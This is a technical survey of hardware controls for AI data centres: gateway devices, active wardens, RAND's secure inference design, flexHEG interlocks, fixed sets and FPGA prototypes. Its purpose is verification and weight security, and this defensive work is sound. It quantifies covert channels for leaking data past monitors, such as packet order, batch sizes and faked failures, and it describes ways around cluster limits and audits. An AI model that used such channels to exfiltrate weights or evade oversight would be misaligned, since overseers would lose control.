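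Rewriting headers is harder because the gateway has to store around 200 bytes for every open connection. A table of 200,000 connections takes 40 megabytes, about the capacity of a large FPGA's internal memory. If the service sent each reader 50 tokens per second, it would be writing four million answers at once, and a separate connection for each would need 800 megabytes. The boundary server could shrink the table by bundling many answers into one connection. The timing buffer is also large, since holding 10 milliseconds of traffic from a 100-gigabit link takes 125 megabytes. Separate memory chips could hold both the table and the buffer, but they would make the board more complicated.

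For large facilities, Cankaya and colleagues would probably translate ports and sequence numbers in software, perhaps with one packet processor for each group of several thousand accelerators. They point out that Google has processed 37 gigabits per second of internet traffic on an ordinary server with little load on its processor. In the working paper, however, Cankaya wants the devices on the network to use fixed logic that reads the headers without interpreting the payload, and to run no software.

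Software gives less protection against intruders than an FPGA. In the treaty design, the splitters limit the damage by letting both sides compare the rewritten headers with the agreed random numbers. A company that installed only the rewriting device, with nobody checking its output, would have a stronger reason to use an FPGA.

### Earlier active wardens

In security research, an active warden is a device that rewrites traffic to remove hidden messages. The name comes from a thought experiment by the cryptographer Gustavus Simmons, in which a warden reads the letters two prisoners use to plan an escape; an active warden also changes the letters.

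Fisk, Fisk and colleagues (2003), in *Eliminating steganography in internet traffic with active wardens*, built software that hid messages in network protocols and a warden that stopped them. They asked how much of a signal a warden can alter before the legitimate user notices. For pictures or sound, the answer depends on human perception. A protocol header has a written specification, so a warden can change anything the specification leaves open, which completely eliminates some hidden channels.

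Rewriting all traffic has an advantage over looking for suspicious traffic. Los Alamos National Laboratory, which also developed active wardens, argued that the damage may already be done by the time anyone reacts to a detected message. Detection is also unreliable. *Evaluating and mitigating network covert channels in diverse traffic contexts* (Li and Song, 2026) found that existing detectors worked inconsistently across applications and sometimes raised many false alarms.

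However, a warden removes only the channels its designers thought of. *Optimization of Warden Network Functions for Mitigating Network Covert Channels* (Litzinger, Keller and Caviglione, 2025) notes that countermeasures are closely tied to particular hiding methods, which makes a general defence difficult, especially in large networks.

*NetWarden* (Xing, Kang and Chen, 2020) provides the best evidence that a warden can keep up with a fast link. Xing and colleagues used a programmable network switch, whose packet-handling circuits accept new rules. Earlier defences slowed connections down, so they added techniques that temporarily speed connections up to compensate. Their warden disrupted both timing and header channels with little effect on the applications they tested. Cankaya and colleagues cite the paper as proof that wardens can handle 100-gigabit links and 200,000 simultaneous connections.

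That result only partly applies to an AI data centre. Xing and colleagues defended against messages hidden within a single connection, but a dishonest operator controls every connection and can hide data in the relationship between them. The hardware also differs, and according to Cankaya, nobody has yet built an active warden in FPGA logic.

### What could still leak

The largest remaining leak is data hidden in the model's answers, because the gateway passes the answers through unchanged. Cankaya and colleagues also estimate how much data an operator could send through packet timing and faked hardware failures.

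Re-timing hides the gaps between packets but not the number of packets in each batch. With a 10-millisecond window on a 100-gigabit-per-second link, a batch can hold up to about 625,000 packets of 200 bytes. By choosing how many packets to send, the operator can encode about 19 bits (log₂ 625,000) in each batch, or 1.9 kilobits per second at 100 windows per second.

The order of the packets can carry far more. If 1,000 connections share the link, the choice of which one sends next can encode up to log₂ 1,000, or about 10, bits. The link can carry 62.5 million packets per second, so the upper limit is around 600 megabits per second, enough to smuggle out a terabyte in under four hours.

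To close both channels, the gateway would send a fixed number of packets per connection in each window and always put the connections in the same order. This would probably waste some bandwidth. For example, a connection with one packet every 10 milliseconds sends 100 packets per second. If an answer streamed at 50 tokens per second, with one token per packet, half the packets would carry dummy data. The operator could still signal by opening and closing connections. Cankaya and colleagues expect this to carry much less information but do not estimate how much.

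Faked failures are a slower channel. The operator can cut an answer short and blame a broken GPU, encoding a message in the cut-off point. In an answer of up to 8,000 tokens, that point can carry about 13 bits. Meta's Llama 3 training had roughly one interruption per 50,000 GPU-hours. That rate would mean 96 a day in a cluster of 200,000 GPUs, and faking failures that often would leak a little over 1,000 bits a day. This estimate assumes each failure cuts off one answer, but a GPU usually works on many answers at once, so the true limit could be higher.

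The table compares these channels before any countermeasure. It also includes port choice, for a data centre that opens 1,000 connections per second.

| Hidden channel | Capacity | Time to leak a 256-bit key | Time to leak 1 TB | Proposed countermeasure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Port numbers | 15 kbit/s | 0.02 seconds | 17 years | Overwrite with agreed random numbers |
| Packets per window | 1.9 kbit/s | 0.13 seconds | 130 years | Fixed number per connection |
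| Packet order, 1,000 connections | Up to 600 Mbit/s | Under a microsecond | Under 4 hours | Fixed order |
| Faked failures | About 1.2 kbit/day | 5 hours | 18 million years | Check failure rates, or add fake failures at random |

Apart from packet order, none of these channels is a practical way to steal a large model, but they could leak small results. For example, an undeclared job might search for a weakness in an enemy's code and need to send out only a short description of it. Cankaya and colleagues accept that no gateway can stop every bit from leaking and suggest also measuring how much computing the cluster does, so that a hidden job shows up as missing capacity.

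### Checking a sample of the records

The auditor can check a random sample of the hashes rather than all of them. If a fraction p of the records is false and the auditor checks k records at random, the chance of finding at least one false record is 1 − (1 − p)^k. With p at 0.001 and k at 3,200, this is about 96 percent. The total number of records makes almost no difference, so a very large data centre needs about as many checks as a small one.

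The formula requires many more checks when the false records are a tiny fraction of the total. Suppose an operator secretly trains a one-terabyte model and smuggles it out over a year, disguised as customers' answers. The 100,000-GPU service sends out about 1.26 million terabytes a year in its wasteful streaming format, so the model makes up less than one millionth of the traffic. The auditor would have to check about four million records to have a 96 percent chance of catching at least one false record. That is still practical, because at 100 tokens per record they contain only as many tokens as the cluster writes in two seconds, although the check also has to process the prompts and earlier parts of each answer.

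Cankaya describes how such a check might work. The operator brings the requested records into a sealed room inside the data centre, which holds three small clusters from different supply chains. The operator trusts one of them, the auditor trusts another and a third party trusts the last. Each cluster repeats the computation, and a verdict leaves the room only if all three agree.

AI accelerators are too complicated to trust fully, so each cluster would have a much simpler device, possibly a custom FPGA, to manage them. This device would give the accelerators the inputs, withhold the answer that the operator claims to have produced, and compare that answer with theirs. A compromised accelerator could not fake a match because it would not have the operator's answer.

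The checks work only if the operator can explain nearly everything that leaves the cluster, including remote logins, file transfers, job-scheduling messages and the model's answers. Ordinary operating systems also divide the same data into packets differently from one run to the next, so the operator would have to store all the traffic or install special networking software that always divides the data in the same way.

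A mismatch does not prove cheating, since a software bug or a flipped bit in memory could also cause one. The two countries would need to agree in advance how to investigate, because a state that expects to get away with blaming a malfunction has less reason to obey the treaty.

### From simulation to hardware

Cankaya and colleagues have tested their design only in a Python simulation, which ran at about 39 megabits per second. A single 100-gigabit link is some 2,500 times as fast. The simulation's speed is a poor guide to how fast an FPGA would run, since Python is slow and other people have built fast versions of most of the parts. It is harder to know whether the parts work together when a capable attacker is trying to defeat them. The proposed demonstration would need only one AI server, an FPGA-based gateway and a second server to do the checking.

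The gateway does not limit hidden messages in incoming data. Customers can write whatever they like in a prompt, so an operator could easily send secret instructions to a job inside the cluster. Rewriting each prompt to preserve only its meaning might remove these instructions, but could also make the answers worse.

The scheme also assumes that data can leave the building only through the gateway, which adds very little if the operator can run an extra fibre around it. An operator who owns the site could try to send data by radio, through the power lines or through changes in temperature. Cankaya proposes that the auditor install sensors for suspicious radio and sound signals, inspect the cabling and monitor everyone who enters or leaves.

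### RAND's secure inference data centre

RAND's design is instead for a secure inference data centre, which runs trained models for users while protecting the weights, the algorithms and the users' data from the most advanced state attackers. It is a new building designed for SL5, whereas the Secure Gateway Device is meant to fit existing data centres.

The design starts with partitioning, which divides the system into zones so that an intruder who breaks into one does not automatically reach the rest. A machine that receives users' requests, for example, does not need to read the weights. Data diodes, links that can physically carry data in only one direction, connect some of the zones. An optical diode can have a laser only at the sending end and a light detector only at the receiving end, so no software change can reverse the flow.

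A diode is well suited to loading new weights into a protected zone. TCP does not work across it because acknowledgements cannot return, so the sender has to add redundant data that lets the receiver repair any losses. A model that answers remote users needs traffic in both directions. An operator could use one diode for requests and another for answers, which would stop weights from leaking out along the request line. Weights could still leave through the answer line, so that line would need a rate cap or a check on its contents.

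Srinivasan and Vasu (2026), in *Broadcast Zero-Trust Edge Computing*, describe an AI terminal with no outgoing line. It runs its model locally, receives data through a diode or a one-way broadcast, and gets its encryption keys over a separate optical channel. This would suit someone sitting at the terminal but not a cluster with remote users. The paper's evidence is a formal argument about a defined attacker, and Srinivasan and Vasu have applied for a patent on parts of the design.

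RAND calls for formally verified protocols wherever data has to cross between zones. Formal verification uses mathematics to prove that a design follows a rule for every possible input, while ordinary testing covers only the inputs tried. A suitable rule might be that only messages of a certain format and length can leave the zone that holds the weights. However, the proof does not show that the rule is strict enough to protect the weights. For example, a rule that allows free text also allows weights encoded as text.

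RAND calls its approach "concept-to-circuit". Engineers give each component only the features that its job requires and use formal methods on those that matter most for security. Having fewer features makes the proofs easier and gives an attacker less to exploit. Either an FPGA or an ASIC could implement such a circuit. With an FPGA, the operator would also need some assurance that the vendor's software had faithfully translated the proven design into a bitstream.

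The facility would be inconvenient to use, with limited connectivity, fixed software and restricted physical access. RAND accepts these limits and recommends the design for national security, emergency response and pilot projects rather than for general use. A company that updates its models and serving software every few days would find it hard to use. RAND considers the technology ready and wants organisations to begin detailed designs and prototypes. The plan is more credible because its parts are proven, but only a prototype can show whether the whole facility would be secure and still useful.

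### Catching a cheat and stopping a thief

The two designs would handle the same theft differently. If an intruder sent out weights disguised as customers' answers, the Secure Gateway Device would hash them and let them through. An audit might expose the theft weeks later. The risk of exposure could deter a government that fears being caught breaking a treaty, but an audit would not get the weights back. RAND's facility is designed to keep the intruder from reaching the weights. It would do little to reassure a rival country, though, because diodes and partitions do not show an outsider which jobs the operator is running.

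A company worried about theft could still use parts of the gateway design. An FPGA at the boundary could enforce a rate cap, remove hidden messages from headers and timing, and send hashes of all outgoing traffic to the company's own security department. The hashes would also reveal any tampering with the logs that Rinberg and colleagues' answer-checking scheme relies on. If the company trusted its security staff, it could leave out the coin flips and duplicate chips, which would make the device much simpler to build.

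## Design studies of controls between accelerators and the network

Thousands of accelerators can train one model by exchanging data within the cluster, but a gateway at the cluster's edge does not handle that traffic. In *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees*, Petrie and Aarne (2025) propose putting a control between the accelerators and their network. They wrote the report for the Advanced Research and Invention Agency, a British government research funder, and call the proposal flexHEG.

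Like the Secure Gateway Device, flexHEG is mainly meant for agreements between parties that distrust each other. A company or country could prove, without revealing the model, that a training run stayed under an agreed amount of computation. FlexHEG could also stop a run that broke the rules, which the gateway cannot do.

### The Guarantee Processor and the Secure Enclosure

The Guarantee Processor is a small processor that checks whether the accelerator's work follows the rules. It checks locally and issues a signed certificate, so the underlying data never has to leave the device. Its design would be open source and much simpler than an accelerator's, so it would be easier to audit.

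The rules will need updating, but no single country should be able to change them. The Guarantee Processor would therefore accept an update only if a set number of parties, such as five out of seven, had signed it. An operator might avoid an unwelcome update by not installing it. To prevent this, Petrie and Aarne suggest that the accelerator should need an expiring licence that states the oldest version of the rules still allowed. With a three-month licence, an operator could delay a new rule for up to three months. Shorter licences would reduce the delay but create more work. A data diode could let licences into an air-gapped site without letting data out.

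The Secure Enclosure protects the accelerator, the Guarantee Processor and the wires between them, since an operator could otherwise rewire the board. A tamper-evident enclosure shows whether someone has opened it. That may deter a country that wants to look compliant, because inspectors could find the damage, but it won't stop one that openly abandons a treaty. To guard against that, the enclosure would need sensors to detect a break-in and a way to permanently disable the accelerator, such as discharging capacitors into it.

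Enclosed chips are difficult to cool. *Mechanisms for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (Petrie, Aarne and colleagues, 2024), an interim report on the same project, calculates that heat from a 700-watt chip would create a temperature difference of 42 °C across two centimetres of solid copper. Newer chips produce up to 1,200 watts. An enclosure around a whole rack would be easier to design than one around each chip, because liquid or air could pass through its walls, but staff would have to open it more often for repairs.

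Petrie and Aarne expect that state attackers can probably defeat the best enclosures available today, at an unknown cost per device. This is a more serious problem for protecting weights than for limiting training, because a thief may need to break into only one device to steal a model, while a country evading a training limit may have to break into thousands.

### The interlock

A Guarantee Processor could collect information by reading the accelerator's memory over PCIe, or by replacing the server's management module and measuring the board's power use. However, these readings may pass through parts that the operator controls, and a skilled operator could falsify them.

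Petrie and Aarne prefer an interlock, a component that all data and instructions must pass through to reach or leave the accelerator. Sending false data through an interlock harms the training run, because the other accelerators receive the same data. An interlock can also hold data back, while a device that only observes can at most raise an alarm. An auditor therefore has to trust much less about the accelerator's internal design, which helps when the manufacturer keeps that design secret.

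An interlock between an accelerator and the network works only if the accelerator has no other connection. If the accelerator scrambled its data before sending it, the interlock could still detect the data's destination and volume but could not interpret its contents.

The closer an interlock is to the accelerator, the more data per second it has to handle. Each second, NVIDIA's H100 exchanges about 3 terabytes with its memory, 900 gigabytes over NVLink and 128 gigabytes over PCIe. Petrie and Aarne estimate that encrypting the memory traffic would take computation equivalent to 11 percent of the chip's capacity, compared with 3 percent for NVLink and 0.5 percent for PCIe.

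They therefore recommend putting the interlock in the network interface card (NIC), which connects a server to the cluster's network. The NIC is one of the few performance-critical parts that a third party can replace. Amazon already puts its own cards in NVIDIA's rack systems, and its Nitro cards isolate customers' virtual machines from one another. But large cloud companies have built their own network management and encryption around these cards, so replacing them with a flexHEG version would be expensive.

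### Forming an encrypted cluster

Before a job starts, the Guarantee Processors agree on encryption keys. They use public-key cryptography, in which anyone can encrypt a message with a device's public key but only that device's private key can decrypt it. The process has seven steps:

1. The operator declares which devices will send data to which, using each device's unique ID.
2. Each Guarantee Processor works out from this declaration where it will have to send data.
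3. It looks up the recipients' public keys. It can request them from an outside approval service, which may refuse or set limits on bandwidth and time, or find them in a table stored on the device.
4. It generates a random session key and loads it into the circuit that encrypts outgoing data.
5. It encrypts a copy of the session key with each recipient's public key and sends out the copies.
6. Each recipient decrypts its copy. It can also check that it has permission to receive data from that sender.
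7. The recipient loads the session key into the circuit that decrypts incoming data.

From then on, the devices use only the session keys. Public-key encryption is too slow for ongoing traffic, so the design switches to AES-GCM, a widely used method in which both ends share a key. AES-GCM encrypts a running counter to produce random-looking bits, then XORs them with the data. Since these bits do not depend on the data, the circuit can prepare them in advance and add almost no delay. AES-GCM also attaches a tag that reveals whether anyone has altered the message. The sender must never use the same counter value twice with the same key, because an attacker could then forge messages.

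Each sender has one session key for all its recipients. During training, an accelerator often has to send the same data to many others, and a single key lets it encrypt that data once. With a separate key for every pair of devices, a node sending to 1,000 others would have to encrypt the same data 1,000 times.

The drawback is that every recipient has a copy of the sender's key. An attacker who breaks into one node can read everything its senders transmit, including messages for other nodes, and can forge messages from those senders. To catch forgeries, Petrie and Aarne suggest that each sender occasionally use its private key to sign a hash of its recent messages. Recipients don't have that key, so they cannot fake the signature. The signatures would not stop the attacker from reading the messages.

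Some network switches do part of the computation. With NVIDIA's SHARP, for example, the switch adds up partial results from many accelerators and sends each accelerator one total instead of thousands of separate numbers. A switch cannot add numbers that AES-GCM has encrypted. Petrie and Aarne would make these switches full flexHEG nodes, which decrypt the data, add it up and encrypt the total again. Each switch would then need its own Guarantee Processor and Secure Enclosure, and it would be an attractive target because it holds the keys of every node that sends data through it. An operator could instead turn off addition in the switches and accept slower training.

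### What these controls can enforce

Whoever runs the approval service can decide which chips may communicate, how much data they may exchange and for how long. An accelerator without a session key cannot read the traffic even if someone connects it to the right switch. If a treaty limited clusters to 10,000 accelerators, the service could refuse to approve a larger group. The version with a local table gives no outsider this control, but it lets the operator keep its cluster's layout private.

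The interlocks could also keep a running total of the computation that went into a model. The usual unit is the floating-point operation (FLOP), one addition or multiplication of two numbers. Each interlock keeps a table with a count for every accelerator that has contributed to its data, and attaches the table to whatever it sends. The receiving interlock adds any new entries to its own table and, where both tables list the same accelerator, keeps the higher count.

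Keeping a separate entry for each accelerator prevents double counting. Suppose accelerator A performs 2,000 operations and sends the result to B, which performs 1,000 more and sends its result back. If each device kept only a single total, A would add B's 3,000, which already includes A's 2,000, to its own 2,000 and get 5,000. A table that lists 2,000 for A and 1,000 for B gives the correct total of 3,000. A table covering a million accelerators would take about 30 megabytes. Petrie and Aarne consider this small beside the gigabytes that accelerators typically exchange, though it would add a lot of data to short messages unless the interlocks sent only the changed entries.

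An operator might try to reset the count of training operations by exporting a half-trained model and bringing it back as ordinary training data. Petrie and Aarne suggest requiring an auditor's approval or a waiting period before large amounts of outside data can enter. If the limit were 10²⁶ operations per run and the wait were three months, reaching 10²⁷ through a series of runs would take more than two years.

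The count is less reliable for the work inside each accelerator, which the interlock does not measure directly. The interlock could use the accelerator's own performance counters or estimate the work from power use. It could also assume that the chip ran at full speed whenever it was on. This method needs only a trustworthy clock, but it would overcount the work of chips that were often idle.

### What happens inside a rack

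An interlock on the NICs cannot monitor traffic over NVLink, which joins all 72 GPUs in a rack of NVIDIA's NVL72 system. The rack also has separate connections for storage, the internet and management, which an operator could use to bypass the interlock unless those connections had controls too.

This blind spot matters little for a limit on very large training runs. Each GPU in the rack can perform about 2.5 × 10¹⁵ operations per second at 16-bit precision. At 40 percent of that speed, a rack would need about 44 years to reach 10²⁶ operations. But its GPUs have more than 13 terabytes of memory in total, enough for several copies of a trillion-parameter model. An operator could run or fine-tune a powerful model for a forbidden purpose without sending anything suspicious to another rack.

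Petrie and Aarne have a more ambitious plan for checking work inside the accelerator. The operator's software would declare each operation as it happened, and the Guarantee Processor would repeat a random sample to see whether the results matched. They estimate that each accelerator would produce about 10 kilobytes of declarations per second, or a gigabyte per second for a cluster of 100,000. No single device could analyse data at that rate for long, so the Guarantee Processors would have to share the work. The samples would also come from the accelerator's memory over PCIe, which brings back the risk of false readings that the interlock was meant to avoid. Petrie and Aarne call this kind of logging the most significant breakthrough a flexHEG project could achieve, but expect it to need a lot of research.

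### Fixed sets

Kulp and colleagues proposed a simpler approach, called "fixed set", in a 2024 RAND working paper. It builds the limit into the connections. The manufacturer assembles chips into a pod with fast links inside and only a slow link to the outside. Each pod can do useful work, but the slow links make it impractical to combine many pods for a large training run.

*Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (O'Gara, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) compares fixed sets with an adjustable cap. With a cap, every chip has a cryptographic ID and can communicate with only a certain number of others, which a regulator can later raise or lower. Gabriel Kulp and James Petrie helped write the comparison, so it is not an independent assessment of their earlier proposals.

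A fixed set needs less complicated cryptography than flexHEG. The outside link could use the rate limiter described earlier, but choosing the rate is harder. Suppose two pods train a trillion-parameter model together and exchange two bytes per parameter after every step. At one gigabit per second, each exchange takes about four and a half hours, while the step itself may take only ten seconds, so ordinary training would be impractical.

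Newer training methods need much less communication. If the pods exchanged updates only once every 500 steps and compressed them to four bits per parameter, each exchange would take 67 minutes and the pods would have 83 minutes to complete it, so the limit would hardly slow them down. O'Gara and colleagues expect such decentralised training to become a larger problem for limits on cluster size, and they leave open how big a pod should be and how slow its outside link should be. Any rate chosen today could be too generous in a few years, which is a good reason to make it adjustable.

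An attacker could also tamper with a few devices and use them as a bridge between pods. Each pod can average its own updates first, so the bridge has to carry only one set of updates, however many chips the pod contains. This weakness affects any scheme that limits cluster size, including flexHEG, because the attacker does not have to tamper with every device.

Repairs are a particular problem for fixed sets, because staff need to be able to replace a failed chip without being able to add an extra one. At the interruption rate of Meta's Llama 3 training, a 72-GPU rack would be interrupted about once a month, though not every interruption means a broken chip. Petrie and Aarne suggest including spare accelerators in a sealed enclosure. This would be easier in a rack where every chip connects to central switches than in a grid like Google's, where a failed chip disrupts the routes between others.

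*Conditional Export Controls on AI Chips*, by rebuilding.tech, proposes stricter export controls on less secure chips. It gives fixed sets and bandwidth limits as examples of features that could help a chip qualify as secure.

### Using an FPGA as the Guarantee Processor

Petrie and Aarne give three reasons for running some or all of the checks on an FPGA. Outsiders can audit a published configuration. Physical changes to the chip may be easier to spot, since most of an FPGA's grid should look the same. The operator can also load different layouts of the same circuit. Petrie and Aarne say this would make many hardware trojans impractical, because an attacker at the factory could not predict which part of the chip would do what.

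The interim report went further and tentatively suggested using three FPGAs, at least two of which would have to agree before the system acted. If the three came from different manufacturers, an attacker would have to compromise two supply chains. The 2025 report keeps voting as an option but does not commit to FPGAs. Its development plan calls for an open-source circuit design that manufacturers could build into future NICs, and uses FPGAs mainly to test ideas.

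Speed may be part of the reason. The plan calls for hardware that can encrypt 800 or 1,600 gigabits per second, or at least has a clear path to that rate. NVIDIA's ConnectX-8, a current NIC, handles 800 gigabits per second.

A rough calculation suggests that a large FPGA could just about encrypt and decrypt 800 gigabits per second in each direction with AES-GCM. The cipher works on 128-bit blocks, so this rate is 6.25 billion blocks per second. A circuit that accepts one block per clock cycle at 400 megahertz handles 0.4 billion per second, so the FPGA would need 16 copies for outgoing data and another 16 for incoming data. With a 256-bit key, each block goes through 14 rounds, and each round substitutes 16 bytes, using about 32 six-input lookup tables per byte, or roughly 7,200 per copy. The rest of the encryption and the authentication tag might bring each copy to between 15,000 and 20,000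 lookup tables. All 32 copies would then use 480,000 to 640,000, about half to two-thirds of a chip with a million.

That leaves limited room for the NIC's other functions, and wiring so many fast circuits together would be difficult. Storing the keys is easier, since an expanded 256-bit key takes 240 bytes and keys for 10,000 senders would need 2.4 megabytes. An FPGA that replaced the NIC would also need a faster connection to the server than a full-width PCIe 5.0 slot, which can't carry 800 gigabits per second.

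Some FPGAs, such as AMD's Versal Premium series, include fixed encryption circuits that run at 400 gigabits per second. These circuits would solve most of the speed problem but weaken the argument about auditing, because the manufacturer builds them into the chip and they do not appear in the published configuration.

Petrie and Aarne describe two ways to reduce the load. The NIC's existing hardware could do the encryption while the Guarantee Processor controlled the keys, and the Guarantee Processor could read only samples of the data from a buffer. Controlling keys and sampling data is probably the most realistic role for an FPGA at these speeds, although the operator would then have to trust the NIC's manufacturer.

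Alternatively, the devices could authenticate only a random sample of blocks, using a secret schedule. Every block would appear to carry an authentication tag, but only some tags would be real. If the recipient checked one block in 100, an attacker who altered a single block would have a 99 percent chance of going undetected, but one who altered 300 would have only a 5 percent chance. This would catch large-scale tampering with less work than authenticating every block. It would not keep the data secret, so it would be a poor choice for protecting weights.

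Petrie and Aarne would like the Guarantee Processor to repeat the accelerator's calculations at the speed of one of the 192 computing units on a Blackwell chip, or about 13 trillion operations per second. That would take up much of a large FPGA, though they say a slower processor might be good enough.

### Progress towards the 2027 goal

The flexHEG project appears not to have published a working interlock for a modern AI accelerator. In August 2024, Petrie and colleagues reported that work was under way on a proof of concept built from off-the-shelf parts. It was to cost less than $5,000 per unit, most of it for the AI processor, and would not meet all the security requirements. The prototype that Petrie and Aarne mention in 2025 measures power use from outside the accelerator but does not control the accelerator.

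Researchers have built and measured devices that sit on the PCIe connection between a server and an accelerator. *WADJET* (2026) covers authorising whole jobs on accelerators built on FPGAs, rather than using an FPGA to guard a GPU. Cankaya and colleagues point out that several vendors already sell FPGA network cards, so a developer would not need to design a board first.

Petrie and Aarne wanted flexHEG ready for large-scale use by 2027 because companies planned to build so many data centres between 2025 and 2030. This target was already optimistic by their own estimates when they published it in April 2025. They thought deployment could take two to four years if integration proved easy, which meant April 2027 at the earliest. Their estimates for the project's four main parts add up to roughly 50 to 90 person-years, excluding the work of combining them into a complete system.

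An essay from IFP, an American think tank, suggests an even slower start. It calls for a three-year programme, costing about $30 million, to build a mature prototype and demonstrate it in a realistic environment, after which industry would have to turn it into a product. Even if the programme had begun in April 2025, it would have run until 2028.

Building flexHEG into the accelerators themselves would take longer still. Petrie and Aarne allow one to four years for manufacturers to change their designs, then 2.7 to 3.9 years for older chips to stop being useful at the frontier. If manufacturers began in December 2026, the new chips would replace the old ones between the summer of 2030 and late 2034.

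Large-scale deployment in 2027 now looks very unlikely. A limited version could still arrive sooner through new firmware for existing NICs, perhaps with seals and cameras instead of a purpose-built enclosure. This would need the NIC manufacturer's cooperation, because the cards accept only firmware the manufacturer has signed.

A company protecting its own cluster could avoid that dependence by putting FPGAs on the Ethernet cables that leave each rack. The FPGAs could encrypt traffic and restrict which racks communicate, without changes to the accelerators or NICs. In an NVL72 rack with one network port per GPU, they would have to cover 72 connections. Without some kind of enclosure, anyone with access to the rack could bypass an FPGA by moving a cable.

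## Laboratory prototypes and what they measured

Engineers have built and measured devices that do parts of the job described in the design studies. Most come from other fields, such as cloud computing, small embedded systems and military networks. Their designers often planned for a different attacker than the one an AI company would worry about.

### Checking every packet that reaches an accelerator

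*ccAI* (Wang, Tang and colleagues, 2025) describes the prototype closest to a working interlock, an FPGA controller that sits on the PCIe connection between a server and a single accelerator.

The controller brings confidential computing to accelerators that lack it, without changing the accelerators or their drivers. On the server, confidential computing isolates a cloud customer's virtual machine from the provider. NVIDIA's H100 extends this protection to the GPU. Older models such as the A100 do not, so the customer's data travels to them unencrypted, and anyone who controls the operating system or taps the bus can copy it.

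PCIe carries data in packets. Each packet's header gives the type of request, the sender, the receiver and the memory addresses involved. The FPGA looks these up in two tables. The first table lets through only reads and writes from the customer's virtual machine, and the FPGA drops everything else. The second table decides how to treat the packets that remain:

- Model weights and user data get encryption and an integrity check.
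- Commands to the accelerator get an integrity check, and the FPGA also checks that certain settings have permitted values.
- Routine signals such as interrupts pass through unchanged.

Each rule takes up 32 bytes and the tables share four kilobytes, which leaves room for 128 rules.

When the customer sends a prompt, a small program in the virtual machine encrypts it and puts it in a buffer that the provider can see. The accelerator requests the data, and the controller checks and decrypts the packets on their way in. The controller encrypts the answer on its way out and, when the job ends, resets the accelerator to clear its memory. The data is readable on the short connection between controller and accelerator, so both sit in a sealed chassis with pressure and temperature sensors.

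Wang and colleagues assume an attacker who controls the operating system and can read or alter bus traffic. They trust the virtual machine and the accelerator's firmware, and they exclude attacks that only block service or that infer secrets from side effects such as timing. They argue that the design is secure by explaining how it would handle each attack, but they do not report trying the attacks on the prototype.

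An AI company would need to change who sets the rules, because in this design the customer's virtual machine holds the keys and can update the filter. An intruder inside that machine could read the weights and send them out. The controller's startup checks also run on a small processor built into the FPGA. *Enabling Privacy-Preserving, Compute- and Data-Intensive Computing using Heterogeneous Trusted Execution Environment* (2019) describes an earlier FPGA controller for four GPUs, whose built-in processor ran Linux. That was good enough for measuring performance but would be harder to audit.

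### Approving a whole job at once

Checking packets one at a time can miss a harmful job made up of individually harmless packets. *WADJET* addresses this on a chip that combines an ordinary processor with an FPGA, which contains a small accelerator for multiplying matrices. To start a job, the processor writes 12 values into the accelerator's registers. These specify where to find the inputs and weights, where to put the result, and how large the matrices are. The last value starts the accelerator.

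Suppose someone has approved two jobs, one with small matrices and one with large ones. Malicious software could send the addresses from the first job and the sizes from the second. Each write would match one in an approved job, but the accelerator would write a large result into a small buffer and overwrite the memory beyond it. In a software model of 11,000 such mixtures, a check on each separate write let the accelerator start an unapproved job 8,000 times. The other 3,000 mixtures were identical to an approved job.

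A gate in the FPGA solves this by releasing a job only as a whole. A separate board, the authority, encrypts all 12 writes together with a sequence number and attaches an authentication tag. The processor passes this package to the gate but cannot read or alter it. The gate decrypts the job into a holding buffer, checks the tag, and checks that the sequence number is higher than any it has accepted. It records the number as used and only then writes the 12 values to the accelerator's registers. The processor has no other connection to those registers.

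The attacker may control all the ordinary software on the processor, including the operating system. In the hardware test, the accelerator did the matrix multiplications of SmolLM2, a small language model that needs 210 jobs per run. Over 100 runs, the gate released all 21,000 approved jobs. It rejected all 14,700 altered or repeated ones, and it accepted a new approved job after each rejection.

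A formal proof also shows that the gate writes nothing to the accelerator unless the cipher circuit has reported a valid tag. To test the proof, the author planted 12 faults in the design, one at a time, and the proof correctly failed each time. The proof covers the source design but not the vendor software's translation of it into a bitstream, and it assumes the cipher circuit is correct.

The gate has two important limits. On this type of chip, software on the processor can reset the FPGA or load a different circuit, and the prototype relies on the surrounding system to prevent this. The gate also approves addresses without checking the data stored there, so a compromised host could put different weights in an approved buffer. An AI facility that wanted to run only approved models would have to check the weights separately, for example with the file hashes described earlier.

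### Proving which circuit is loaded

All these controls depend on the FPGA running the right circuit. *ShEF* (Zhao, Gao and Kozyrakis, 2022) describes how a customer could confirm this on a rented FPGA in someone else's building. It assumes that the attacker controls all the server's software and has physical access to the FPGA board, but that the chip's manufacturer is honest.

The manufacturer burns a secret key into the chip at the factory and uses it to encrypt the chip's firmware, which contains a second, private key for signing. At power-up, permanent code in the chip decrypts the firmware. The firmware hashes a small program called the Security Kernel and uses the hash and the private key to create a new signing key. It also signs a certificate that links the new key to that version of the kernel, so a modified kernel cannot pass as the original.

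The company that designed the circuit then sends the kernel a random number. The kernel hashes the encrypted bitstream, signs the hash together with the random number, and sends back the signed report. The random number prevents an attacker from reusing an old report. If the signatures and hashes are correct, the company sends the key that decrypts the bitstream, and the kernel loads the circuit. The kernel then monitors the ports through which someone could reprogram or debug the chip.

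An auditor could use the same method to confirm that a facility's rate limiter uses a published design, though a matching hash would not rule out mistakes in that design. Zhao and colleagues ran the whole process on a small board of their own, where it took 5.1 seconds from power-up. Amazon did not allow them to change the startup process on its cloud FPGAs, so they assumed a correct start when they tested performance there.

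*SNO* (Liao, Wu and colleagues, 2025) extended this approach to FPGA network cards. Cloud customers can load their own packet-processing circuits onto such a card, but the provider keeps part of the chip for a circuit called the shell, which carries all the data in and out. *SNO* puts an encryption guard between the customer's circuit and the shell. The guard encrypts everything the customer's circuit sends to the network, to memory or to the host, and decrypts what comes back. It also numbers the packets and rejects any with an unexpected number, which stops the provider from replaying old ones.

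The attacker here is the cloud provider, which follows agreed procedures but may read or tamper with the data. An AI company securing its own cluster is in the opposite position because it operates the hardware and wants to restrict what runs on it. The same guard could encrypt traffic between racks, but at the cluster's edge its encryption would interfere with any device that inspects outgoing messages.

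### Turning a grammar into a circuit

A facility could let out only messages that follow a strict format. *Secure Cross-Domain Data Validation with Field Programmable Gate Arrays* describes a device of this kind, the Secure Transfer Link, which Cliche, Brock and colleagues built with funding from DARPA, the US military's research agency. The device connects two virtual machines with different security levels, which run on separate processor cores of the same chip.

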